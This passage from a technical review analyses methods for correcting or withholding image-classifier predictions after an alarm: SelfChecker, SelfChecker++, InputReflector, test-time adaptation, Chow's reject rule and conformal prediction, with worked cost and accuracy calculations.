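Using the alternative predictions lowered ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 69.52% to 68.85%, a net loss of 67 images. There were 493 false alarms, which implies that the alternatives corrected about 426 of the 2,468 errors caught, or 17%.

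The same calculation works for the other eight pairings, using alarm counts derived from the published rates. The results are approximate because the published figures are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Network | Errors caught | False alarms | Change in right answers | Repairs | Share of caught errors repaired | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvNet | 40 | 23 | +1 | 24 | 60% | 58% |
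| MNIST | VGG-16 | 84 | 31 | +34 | 65 | 77% | 37% |
| FMNIST | ConvNet | 327 | 47 | +21 | 68 | 21% | 14% |
| FMNIST | VGG-16 | 293 | 81 | +3 | 84 | 29% | 28% |
| FMNIST | ResNet-20 | 376 | 91 | +6 | 97 | 26% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 1,210 | 164 | +18 | 182 | 15% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 386 | 107 | +24 | 131 | 34% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 413 | 59 | +3 | 62 | 15% | 14% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 2,797 | 439 | −63 | 376 | 13% | 16% |
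| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 2,468 | 493 | −67 | 426 | 17% | 20% |

The last column is the number of false alarms divided by the number of errors caught. This ratio is 16% and 20% for the CIFAR-100 networks, lower than for several networks that gained from the advice. The losses on CIFAR-100 therefore come mainly from poor advice, not an unusually high proportion of false alarms.

Xiao and colleagues give two reasons for the poor advice. Finding the right class among 100 is harder than among 10, and CIFAR-100 had only 100 validation images per class, compared with 1,000 for CIFAR-10. In their experience, the advice improves accuracy when each class has more than about 200 validation images.

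The layers' disagreement with the network is evidence of an error, but their vote often doesn't identify the right class, even when there are only ten. For two of the CIFAR-10 networks, the vote repaired only 15% of the errors caught, while picking one of the nine other classes at random would repair 11%. Xiao and colleagues don't compare the vote with the simplest alternative, the network's own second most probable class.

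The researchers argue that small gains still matter in safety-critical uses. A self-driving car makes tens of decisions a second, and an improvement of 0.2 percentage points would prevent 20 errors in every 10,000 decisions. But they couldn't test alternative predictions on driving, because the recordings only label situations as normal or anomalous and don't include the correct action.

A more cautious system could replace the classifier's answer only when the advice has a high score, and leave the remaining alarms to a person. Xiao and colleagues didn't test such a rule. For ResNet-20 on FMNIST, perfect advice would have gained 285 right answers after allowing for the 91 false alarms, so there is room for improvement.

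### Replacing a suspicious image with a generated one

SelfChecker++ still uses the layer vote to confirm or cancel alarms, but gets its advice from a *generative adversarial network*. This consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is a real training image rather than a generated one. Their shared objective is

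$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\ln(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator learns to raise this value by distinguishing the two kinds of image, and the generator learns to lower it by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. Since the generator learns only from ordinary training images, its output should resemble them and leave out adversarial changes or unusual noise.

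When an image $x$ triggers an alarm, SelfChecker++ looks for the closest image that the generator can produce:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert^2$$

The method starts from a random $z$ and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the difference in pixel values. It then repeats the search from a second random start and keeps the closer result. The original network classifies the generated image $G(z^*)$, and its answer becomes the alternative prediction. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, the network mistakes a blurry 2 for a 6 but classifies the generated replacement correctly.

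Unlike SelfChecker's vote, this method can return the original prediction. A false alarm therefore replaces a correct prediction with a wrong one only if the network classifies the generated image differently.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of ordinary and adversarial images, using the same four attacks as in their alarm tests. These are the average accuracies over the attacks:

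| Dataset | Network alone | Layer vote | Flagged images replaced | All images replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51.6% | 54.5% | 83.9% | 73.4% |
| FMNIST | 46.3% | 48.8% | 67.7% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.2% | 50.2% | 57.1% | 27.2% |
| Mean | 48.68% | 51.20% | 69.57% | 55.27% |

Accuracy rose by nearly 21 points overall, but the gain was 32 points on MNIST and only 9 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 alarm caught about 77% of the errors, so missed errors explain only part of the difference. The published rates imply that SelfChecker++ repaired between 22% and 27% of the errors it caught on CIFAR-10, compared with between 53% and 62% on FMNIST. It seems much harder to generate a useful alternative prediction for a colour photograph than for a simple picture of clothing.

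The results with all images replaced support this explanation. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 27% when every image was replaced. If about half the images were ordinary, the network could have classified at most 54% of them correctly after replacement, compared with 92% of the originals. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the generator reproduces what is common in the training data and loses other features that the network uses. Replacing only the flagged images limits the drop in accuracy.

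Three of the MNIST accuracies are higher than the published alarm rates allow. Under the PGD attack, the network alone classified 53.05% of the images correctly, and the alarm caught 39.83% of its errors. Even if SelfChecker++ had corrected every error it caught and changed no correct predictions, accuracy would have been 71.75%, but the paper reports 89.20%. The figures for ADAPT and FGSM also exceed their maximums by about 2 points each. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Reducing the three figures to their maximums would lower the overall mean from 69.57% to about 68%, so the method would still do much better than the layer vote.

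The tests don't include images that are only blurred or brightened, and there is a reason to expect trouble with brightness. Suppose brightening adds the same amount $c$ to each of the $n$ pixels of an image $y$, without pushing any pixel past its maximum. The quantity that the search minimises is then

$$\lVert G(z) - (y + c) \rVert^2 = \lVert G(z) - y \rVert^2 - 2c \sum_i (G(z)_i - y_i) + nc^2$$

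The first term favours an image close to the original, but the second favours one that is brighter overall. For a white digit on a black background, the search may therefore return a digit with thicker strokes or a different digit that covers more of the picture.

After an alarm, the search takes up most of the checking time, from 42 milliseconds for ConvNet to 217 for ResNet-20. It is slower for larger classifiers because Xiao and colleagues gave the generator a design similar to the classifier's. They found that more steps or random starts took much longer and improved accuracy only slightly.

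Later methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes several that restore a distorted image before a classifier sees it, and identifies similar weaknesses. The repeated steps cause delays, and restoration may remove details that the classifier needs. Restored images can also differ from the classifier's training images in ways that reduce its accuracy. To address this, one method, SDA, fine-tunes the classifier on diffusion-generated images before deployment.

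Replacement is also a weaker defence against an attacker who knows about it, because the attacker could look for an altered image whose generated replacement is misclassified too. The SelfChecker++ tests didn't include such attacks.

### Returning the label of a similar training image

When the detector described earlier flags an input for repair, InputReflector uses a second network to find a training image with the same meaning, rather than generating a new image. Both networks add layers to the classifier's feature layers to turn an image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers designed so that distances between images are informative.

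Two thresholds on the detector's score, the distance $d(x)$ from a new image to the nearest training image, determine what happens next:

| Distance | Treatment of the image |
|---|---|
| $d(x) < K_{\text{in}}$ | Familiar: keep the classifier's prediction |
| $K_{\text{in}} \leq d(x) \leq K_{\text{out}}$ | Deviating: look for a similar training image |
| $d(x) > K_{\text{out}}$ | Out of distribution: alert a person |

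Xiao and colleagues set the thresholds using the distances from validation images to their nearest training images, though they don't give an exact rule.

To make these distances meaningful, the detector trains on ordinary images, blurred versions and extremely blurred versions. Let $a$ be the distance between two different ordinary images of the same class, $b$ the distance from an ordinary image to a blurred one of that class, and $c$ the distance to an extremely blurred one. The network minimises

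$$\max(a - b + m_1, 0) + \max(b - a - m_2, 0) + \max(a - c + m_2, 0)$$

with margins $m_1 = 0.5$ and $m_2 = 1$. The first term pushes blurred images at least 0.5 farther away than ordinary ones. The second stops them from being more than 1 farther away, and the third pushes extremely blurred images beyond that limit.

For example, distances of $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 1.0$ give a loss of 0.4, because both kinds of blurred image are too close. If training increases $b$ to 0.9 and $c$ to 1.4, the loss falls to zero.

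The second network has a different task. It must place a blurred 7 near other 7s, whereas the detector must place it at a distance from sharp images. Its training uses four images at a time: an anchor image, another of the same class, and two from other classes. The loss is

$$\max(d_{\text{same}} - d_{\text{other}} + \alpha_1, 0) + \max(d_{\text{same}} - d_{\text{pair}} + \alpha_2, 0)$$

Here $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance from the anchor to the farthest image of its own class in the current training batch, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the nearest image of another class. $d_{\text{pair}}$ is the smallest distance between two images from different classes, neither of which is the anchor's class. The first term separates the anchor's class from the others, and the second makes every class compact compared with the gaps between classes. The margin $\alpha_1$ is larger than $\alpha_2$,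 so the first term has priority. Using the farthest and nearest images focuses training on the hardest cases in each batch.

When a deviating image arrives, InputReflector finds the training image with the closest embedding in the second network and returns that image's recorded label, without running the classifier on the training image. This is in effect a second, nearest-neighbour classifier, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as repairing the input. InputReflector needs the original classifier's feature layers, so it wouldn't work with an online service that returns only predictions.

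### Reflection compared with retraining

A simpler way to handle blurred images is *data augmentation*, which means adding blurred copies to the training set and retraining the classifier. Xiao and colleagues compared this with InputReflector, using the same blurred images for both. The tests mixed familiar images with the same kind of deviating images as in the detection tests. The original classifier gets nearly all of the deviating images wrong, so its accuracy on the mix is about 50%.

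For blur, brightness, contrast and zoom, the mean accuracies were 50.08% for the original network, 84.63% with InputReflector and 84.02% after retraining. The published version adds rotation and shear, which slants an image sideways. These are the averages over three datasets and three networks:

| Change | Network alone | SelfChecker's advice | Retrained on blurred images | InputReflector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
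| Blur | 50.8% | 53.0% | 91.6% | 90.8% |
| Brightness | 49.5% | 54.0% | 79.3% | 81.4% |
| Contrast | 49.6% | 54.4% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| Zoom | 50.4% | 53.0% | 82.8% | 82.5% |
| Rotation | 48.2% | 53.1% | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| Shear | 47.3% | 52.0% | 71.2% | 71.1% |

Across all six changes, InputReflector averaged 80.09% and retraining averaged 79.71%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. InputReflector did better on brightness and contrast, retraining did slightly better on blur, and the two were almost equal on the other three. Both methods learned from the same blurred images, so most of the improvement probably comes from those images rather than from the search for a similar training image.

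InputReflector was also meant to cope better with changes that developers hadn't anticipated, but the evidence for this is mixed. Xiao and colleagues also trained both methods on zoomed images as well as blurred ones. They report that this raised InputReflector's average accuracy by 2.48%, but their tables show a much smaller gain. Its accuracy on the zoom mixtures rose from 82.5% to 88.4%, as expected. Its average on the four changes missing from the training data fell slightly, from 76.8% to 76.0%, though this was still higher than retraining's 74.7%.

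InputReflector has a clearer advantage in leaving the original classifier unchanged. Xiao and colleagues showed this by adding adversarial examples to the blurred training images. The original network correctly classified 92.0% of ordinary test images. Retraining with the adversarial examples lowered this to 89.9%, while InputReflector reached 92.5%. On the mixtures of familiar and deviating images, InputReflector averaged 75.4% and the retrained network 74.1%. Both averages are well below the results without adversarial examples, so the poor training data also reduced InputReflector's accuracy.

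InputReflector can also alert a person to an image that seems to belong to no known class. Retraining on blurred copies doesn't add this ability. A developer could combine the retrained classifier with InputReflector's detector, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test that combination. Such a test would show whether the second network adds anything once the classifier has learned from blurred images.

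InputReflector and the retrained network took about the same time to train, at 39.5 and 42 minutes. In use, InputReflector took about three times as long as the retrained network and about a twelfth as long as SelfChecker. The paper reports 2.86 seconds per image for InputReflector, 0.98 for the retrained network and 34.33 for SelfChecker. These times are probably for a thousand images, since SelfChecker took about 35 milliseconds per image in the earlier tests.

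InputReflector was much less successful on images made by four software-testing tools that look for inputs on which a network fails. The original networks classified almost none of these images correctly. InputReflector's average accuracy ranged from 20% on images from RobOT to 58% on images from DLFuzz. On CIFAR-10, it was right on only 6% of RobOT's images and 11% of ADAPT's.

### Newer methods for repairing inputs and networks

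The *Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* groups recent methods for correcting a classifier after deployment by what they change: the input, a few of the network's parameters, small added components, the whole network, or an external memory. It recommends the smallest change that can deal with the expected shift. Changing only the input, as SelfChecker++ does, leaves the classifier intact, so a bad repair of one image can't affect the next. One method adjusts the camera's settings to suit the classifier and the scene before the picture is taken.

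*Test-time adaptation* changes the network itself during use, based on the unlabelled images it receives. A well-known method, Tent, adjusts a small set of parameters to make the network's predictions more confident. If a prediction is wrong, this adjustment can reinforce the mistake. A bad update can therefore spoil many later predictions, whereas a false alarm in SelfChecker spoils only one.

Some methods therefore check which predictions are suitable for learning. Older ones often keep only the most confident predictions. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, instead test how stable a prediction is under two kinds of change to the image. One kind preserves the image's meaning, so a reliable prediction should stay the same, and the other alters it. They report that this separates reliable from unreliable examples better and lets the network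 learn from more examples.

Results also depend on how the network receives the images. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) distinguishes "mild" tests from "wild" ones. In a mild test, every image in a batch has the same kind of distortion, and the classes appear in random order. A wild test may provide only one image at a time, mix several distortions or make some classes much more common than others. *MoETTA* (2025) presents a method for mixed distortions and reports higher accuracy than seven other adaptation methods in all six of its settings. Its tests used batches of 64 images, so they don't show how the method would handle a single flagged image, the case SelfChecker is designed for.

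Adaptation can correct some of the original network's errors. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) reports significantly better predictions on images that the network first got wrong. Its method took 15.5 minutes to adapt to 15 kinds of corruption in ImageNet images, compared with 8.5 minutes for Tent and 54 minutes for the slowest method tested.

Retraining has become more targeted too. *SafeFix* (2025) identifies attributes shared by failures, then uses a diffusion model to generate new training images with those attributes. A vision-language model filters out images that don't have the intended meaning. The method improved accuracy on under-represented groups of images for several types of network. Its main limitations are the computation needed to generate and filter the images, biases inherited from the two models, and a fixed list of attributes, which leaves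 other causes of failure uncorrected.

A useful way to compare repairs comes from *Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* (2026), which studies edits to a network's stored weights. It measures the share of lost accuracy that a repair recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy after repair} - \text{accuracy with the fault}}{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy with the fault}}$$

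The paper counts a model as repaired if the recovery is at least 0.8. It also records edits that lower the score by more than half a point and edits to models that had no fault. An average gain in accuracy can hide both kinds of harm.

In the InputReflector tests with four kinds of change, the recovery is 0.82 for InputReflector, 0.81 for retraining and 0.08 for SelfChecker's advice. These figures take the original networks' 92.0% accuracy on ordinary images as normal. With rotation and shear included, the recovery drops to 0.72 for InputReflector and 0.71 for retraining. For SelfChecker++ on CIFAR-10, tested on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, it is only 0.20.

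The accuracy with the fault is often unknown because the correct labels arrive late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by reproducing the observed change on older data with known labels. The method separates real changes in the population from faults in the data, such as errors in preparing the model's inputs. It can then estimate both the model's current performance and how much fixing the faults would improve it. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally made both estimates more accurate.

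## Refusing to answer, handing over, or giving several labels

In nine of SelfChecker's ten original tests, most of the labels it substituted after an alarm were wrong. Instead of substituting a label, a system can refuse to answer and pass the case to a person, switch to a safe default such as slowing down, or return a short list of candidate labels. Weiss and Tonella add that a system dealing with customers could ask the user for more information and try again. The best choice depends on the consequences of errors and refusals.

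### When refusing is cheaper than answering

The standard rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs $C$, a refusal costs $R$ and a right answer costs nothing. If the classifier's top answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering costs $(1-p)C$ on average. Refusing is cheaper when this exceeds $R$, so the system should answer only if

$$p > 1 - \frac{R}{C}$$

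If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for a handover, the system answers only when its prediction has more than a 90% probability of being correct. At 95%, the average penalty for answering is 0.5, which is less than the penalty for a handover. At 80%, it is 2, so the system hands over. If the penalty for an error were 100, the threshold would rise to 99%.

Operators who can't say how bad a refusal is compared with an error may instead limit the error rate or the share of refusals. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best rule under either limit has the same form as Chow's and differs only in its threshold. It refuses the inputs with the highest expected loss. A hospital whose doctors can review a fifth of all cases would therefore give them the fifth in which the classifier is most likely to be wrong.

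### What miscalibration does to the rule

Chow's rule is optimal only if $p$ is the true probability, which is impossible to know exactly in practice, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). Softmax confidence is often a poor substitute. Suppose a network gives 1,000 predictions a confidence of 95%, but only 800 are right. The rule accepts them all, and the 200 errors cost 2,000, whereas handing over all 1,000 cases would have cost 1,000. Underconfidence is wasteful too. If 1,000 predictions have a confidence of 85% and 950 are right, the rule hands them all over at a cost of 1,000, whereas accepting them would have cost 500.

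Some calibration errors don't change the decision, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies. A network that assigns 99% confidence to answers that are right 93% of the time is overconfident, but with a threshold of 90%, the decision to answer is still correct.

If the same distortion affects all confidences, developers can correct for it by choosing the threshold with the lowest total penalty for errors and refusals on labelled examples. A single threshold works less well if the same confidence corresponds to different accuracy in different groups of inputs. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measures the difference for a model that would average a penalty of 0.306 per item if it answered everything, with each error counting as 1.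 Recalibrating each group before applying a single threshold lowered the average penalty by up to 0.028 per item, compared with applying a single threshold to the original confidences. The largest reduction came when each refusal carried a penalty of 0.15, which would also be the average penalty for refusing everything.

Keeping the original confidences and choosing a separate threshold for each group saved almost exactly as much. Recalibration didn't change the order of items within a group, so a single threshold on the recalibrated confidences was equivalent to a separate threshold for each group on the original ones. Some other calibration methods do change the order, sometimes for the worse. Rabanser and Papernot cite evidence that histogram binning, which gives all predictions in a confidence range the same new value, consistently makes it harder to separate errors from correct predictions.

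### Returning several labels with conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of labels that includes the right one with a probability the user chooses. It works with any classifier but needs labelled calibration examples that the classifier hasn't trained on. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

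Every possible label for an input gets a score, which is higher the less the label seems to fit. A simple score is 1 minus the label's softmax probability. The developer computes the score of the true label for each of $n$ calibration examples and chooses an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, the system returns every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

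With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, $k$ is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every label with a probability of at least 15%. For a handwritten 7 with 84% for "7" and 11% for "1", it returns only "7". For an image with 48% for "1" and 45% for "4", it returns both. If no digit reaches 15%, the set is empty.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. The score of the new input's true label brings the number of scores to 100. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, that score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks (ignoring ties). The set includes the true label if its score is among the lowest 90, so the chance is 90%. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor classifier will generally produce larger sets. With fewer than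 nine calibration examples, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the system has to return every label.

### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with a particular set can be lower. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested this on ImageNet by drawing 1,000 random calibration images 1,000 times. Coverage averaged 90.1%, but it reached 90% in only 55% of the draws. Stricter thresholds raised that share to between 90% and 100%, but also increased the average number of labels per image from 1.8 to between 2.0 and 2.7.

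Coverage is also an average over inputs. Zhou and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that has memorised 90% of a population and fails on everyone else. Its label sets could reach 90% coverage while missing the right label for the remaining 10%, where a warning would be most useful.

A system that uses conformal prediction can also refuse to answer unless the prediction set contains exactly one label. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) analyses this rule for two classes, treating an empty set as a sign that the input is unfamiliar and a set with both labels as a sign that it is ambiguous.

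A coverage of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of the accepted answers are right. With two classes, a set with both labels can't be wrong and an empty set always is. If $e$ is the share of inputs with an empty set and $s$ the share with a single label, and the overall miss rate is exactly $\alpha$, the error rate among accepted answers is

$$\frac{\alpha - e}{s}$$

If the miss rate is 10%, no sets are empty and 40% of inputs get a single label, a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues report that earlier papers used several formulas for this error rate among accepted answers, none of them fully correct for the setting in question.

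A similar problem arises if the system returns label sets only after an alarm. The guarantee applies to all inputs taken together, but flagged inputs are harder than average, so coverage on them will probably be below 90%. Calibrating only on flagged examples solves this but requires far more labelled data. SelfChecker flagged about 5% of a VGG-16 network's predictions on CIFAR-10, so developers would need about 2,000 labelled images to obtain 99 flagged ones.

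### Conformal prediction on deviating inputs

The counting argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new input is equally likely. Deviating inputs violate this assumption. If the calibration images are sharp and the new image is blurred, the network tends to give the true label a lower probability, so the true label's score is more likely to be among the highest ten than it would be under exchangeability.

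A change in how often each class occurs can also break the guarantee, even if the images look the same. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this by resampling a test set to change the class frequencies. Coverage can differ between classes, so overall coverage falls if the poorly covered ones become more common. The paper suggests collecting new calibration data for each setting where the classifier will be used.

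Long and colleagues measured the loss on corrupted ImageNet images, using sharp images for calibration and a target of 90%. With random noise, coverage fell from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the strongest. They also tested methods that allow for a limited shift by raising the threshold. These are results for the mildest level of motion blur:

| Method | Average coverage | Calibration sets that reached 90% coverage | Median labels per set |
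|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 |
| Allowance for shift | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 |
| Allowance for shift and for an unlucky calibration set | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 |

A set of seven labels out of a thousand can still help a person, but much less than a set of two. Another method in the test had an average coverage of 96.7%, but it returned all thousand classes in 34% of the trials. The researchers chose the size of the allowance so that the method in the middle row would reach 90% coverage at the mildest level of corruption. A developer who doesn't know how strong the blur will be can't do this. All the methods lost coverage as the corruption increased.

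Other methods estimate the shift from the new inputs. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use unlabelled images from the new setting to decide how much weight to give each calibration example. They compute the score of every possible label for each new image, which limits what the true label's score could be. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on new images with labels derived from the classifier's predictions. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the sets larger.

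Zhou and colleagues instead collect a few true labels in the new setting. They use some to train an *audit model*, which predicts whether the original classifier is right, and the rest for calibration. With two classes, if the audit model gives the classifier's answer a 70% chance of being right, the other label gets 30%. The average guarantee holds in the new setting because the calibration examples come from it, but the labels have to arrive before conditions change again. An inaccurate audit model can make the sets less informative but can't invalidate the guarantee, so this is a good use for a self-checker.

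### How many errors become refusals

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* that developers should aim to turn errors into refusals rather than correct answers, because the rest of a system can handle a missing answer more easily than a wrong one. A *fail-controlled classifier* has added components that turn errors into refusals. The paper compares several designs, including a simple one that refuses to answer whenever the softmax confidence is below 80%.

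With this threshold, DenseNet, an image classifier, labelled 62.2% of inputs correctly and 5.1% wrongly and gave no answer for 32.7%, averaged over pictures of flowers, faces and food. A different checker on the same network refused only 3.2% of inputs and left 78.7% right and 18.1% wrong, so without any checker the network must have been right on between 78.7% and 81.9%. The threshold therefore removed about three quarters of the errors, but also between 21% and 24% of the right answers. The network had classified at least half of the refused inputs correctly.

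Whether the threshold is worthwhile depends on how much worse an error is than a refusal. If an error carries a penalty of 10 and a refusal a penalty of 1, the threshold reduces the average penalty per input from about 2 to 0.84. It no longer helps when the penalty for an error is less than about 2 to 2.5 times the penalty for a refusal. The researchers chose 80% after seeing the experimental results, so a threshold chosen in advance might do somewhat worse.

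The results on tabular data varied more. Khokhar and colleagues combined the 80% threshold with a second model that screened the inputs. For a classifier that detects network attacks, errors fell from 12.3% to 2.5% of inputs, but the system refused to answer on 22.3%, and the classifier would have been right on more than half of those. For a classifier that detects air and oil leaks in a metro system, errors fell from 12.6% to almost zero, and the classifier would have been wrong on nearly all the inputs the system refused.

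A refused case can also go to another classifier before it goes to a person. Khokhar and colleagues tested chains in which each classifier answers only if all the earlier ones have refused. Each extra classifier adds another chance of a confident mistake. When the last classifier in a chain for images rarely refused, the whole chain behaved much like DenseNet alone, with few refusals and many errors.

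### When nobody can take over

Chow's rule treats the cost of a refusal as fixed, but a handover costs more when people are slow, busy or wrong. If reviewing a case costs $r$ and the reviewer errs with probability $h$, the full cost of the handover is

$$R = r + hC$$

With a review cost of 1, an error cost of 10 and a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time, $R$ is 1.5 and the threshold for answering drops from 90% to 85%. The reviewer's error rate $h$ should be measured on refused cases, because these are often ambiguous or of poor quality and people may also find them harder than average.

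Alarms can also come faster than people can deal with them. A checker that raises false alarms on 2% of correct predictions would produce about 36 a minute on a camera recording 30 frames a second. Alarms tend to come in clusters, since a bank of fog affects every frame recorded in it, so a review team large enough for an average day could be overwhelmed in the worst conditions.

A moving vehicle may not have time to hand control to its driver. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels nearly 140 metres in five seconds. If the driver needs that long to understand the situation, the car must begin a safe stop by itself in the meantime.

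The right fallback depends on the task. Khokhar and colleagues note that a car can refuse an uncertain reading of a traffic sign if it recognises the sign soon enough afterwards, or it can check the reading against GPS data. If it can't tell whether there is a pedestrian ahead, it may have to brake hard. Railway systems already treat a component that stops sending messages as faulty and can move to a safe state. An aircraft can't just stop, so its other systems have to keep working without the missing answer.

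A set of labels sometimes makes a handover unnecessary. If a car's classifier returns both 50 and 60 as possible speed limits, the car can drive at 50 whichever is right. This works only if one action is acceptable for every label in the set.

### When a substitute label is better than refusing

After an alarm, let $p$ be the probability that the original answer is right and $q$ the probability that the substitute is. Keeping the original costs $(1-p)C$ on average, substituting costs $(1-q)C$ and refusing costs $R$. Substitution is the cheapest option if

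$$q > p \quad \text{and} \quad q > 1 - \frac{R}{C}$$

Xiao and colleagues' accuracy figures test only the first condition, because they count correct answers and don't allow for refusals. With a penalty of 10 for an error and 1 for a handover, the second condition requires the substitute to be right more than 90% of the time. SelfChecker's advice for ResNet-20 on FMNIST was right after about 21% of alarms. Over the 467 alarms, the total penalty would be 3,760 for keeping the original answers, about 3,700 for substituting the advice and 467 for refusing. Substitution would have a lower total penalty than refusal only if the penalty for a refusal were more than 79% of the penalty for an error. Even for VGG-16 on MNIST, where the advice was most accurate, this threshold is about 43%.

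These are averages, so using only high-scoring advice and refusing the rest might still help. But SelfChecker's advice scores aren't calibrated probabilities, so developers would first have to check on labelled examples how often advice with a given score is right.

A high penalty for refusing strengthens the case for giving a substitute label. If the only alternative is an emergency stop with a penalty of 4, compared with 10 for an error, a substitute needs to be right only 60% of the time. If refusing carries the same penalty as an error, the system should always give its most probable label.

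The calculation changes again when some errors are worse than others, so Franc and colleagues give each combination of true and predicted label its own penalty. Suppose a car's classifier gives a traffic light an 80% probability of being green and 20% of being red. The penalty is 10 for driving through a red light, 1 for stopping at a green one, and 1.5 for handing over to the driver. The average penalty is 2 for answering "green" and 0.8 for answering "red", so the car should treat the light as red, even though it is probably green.
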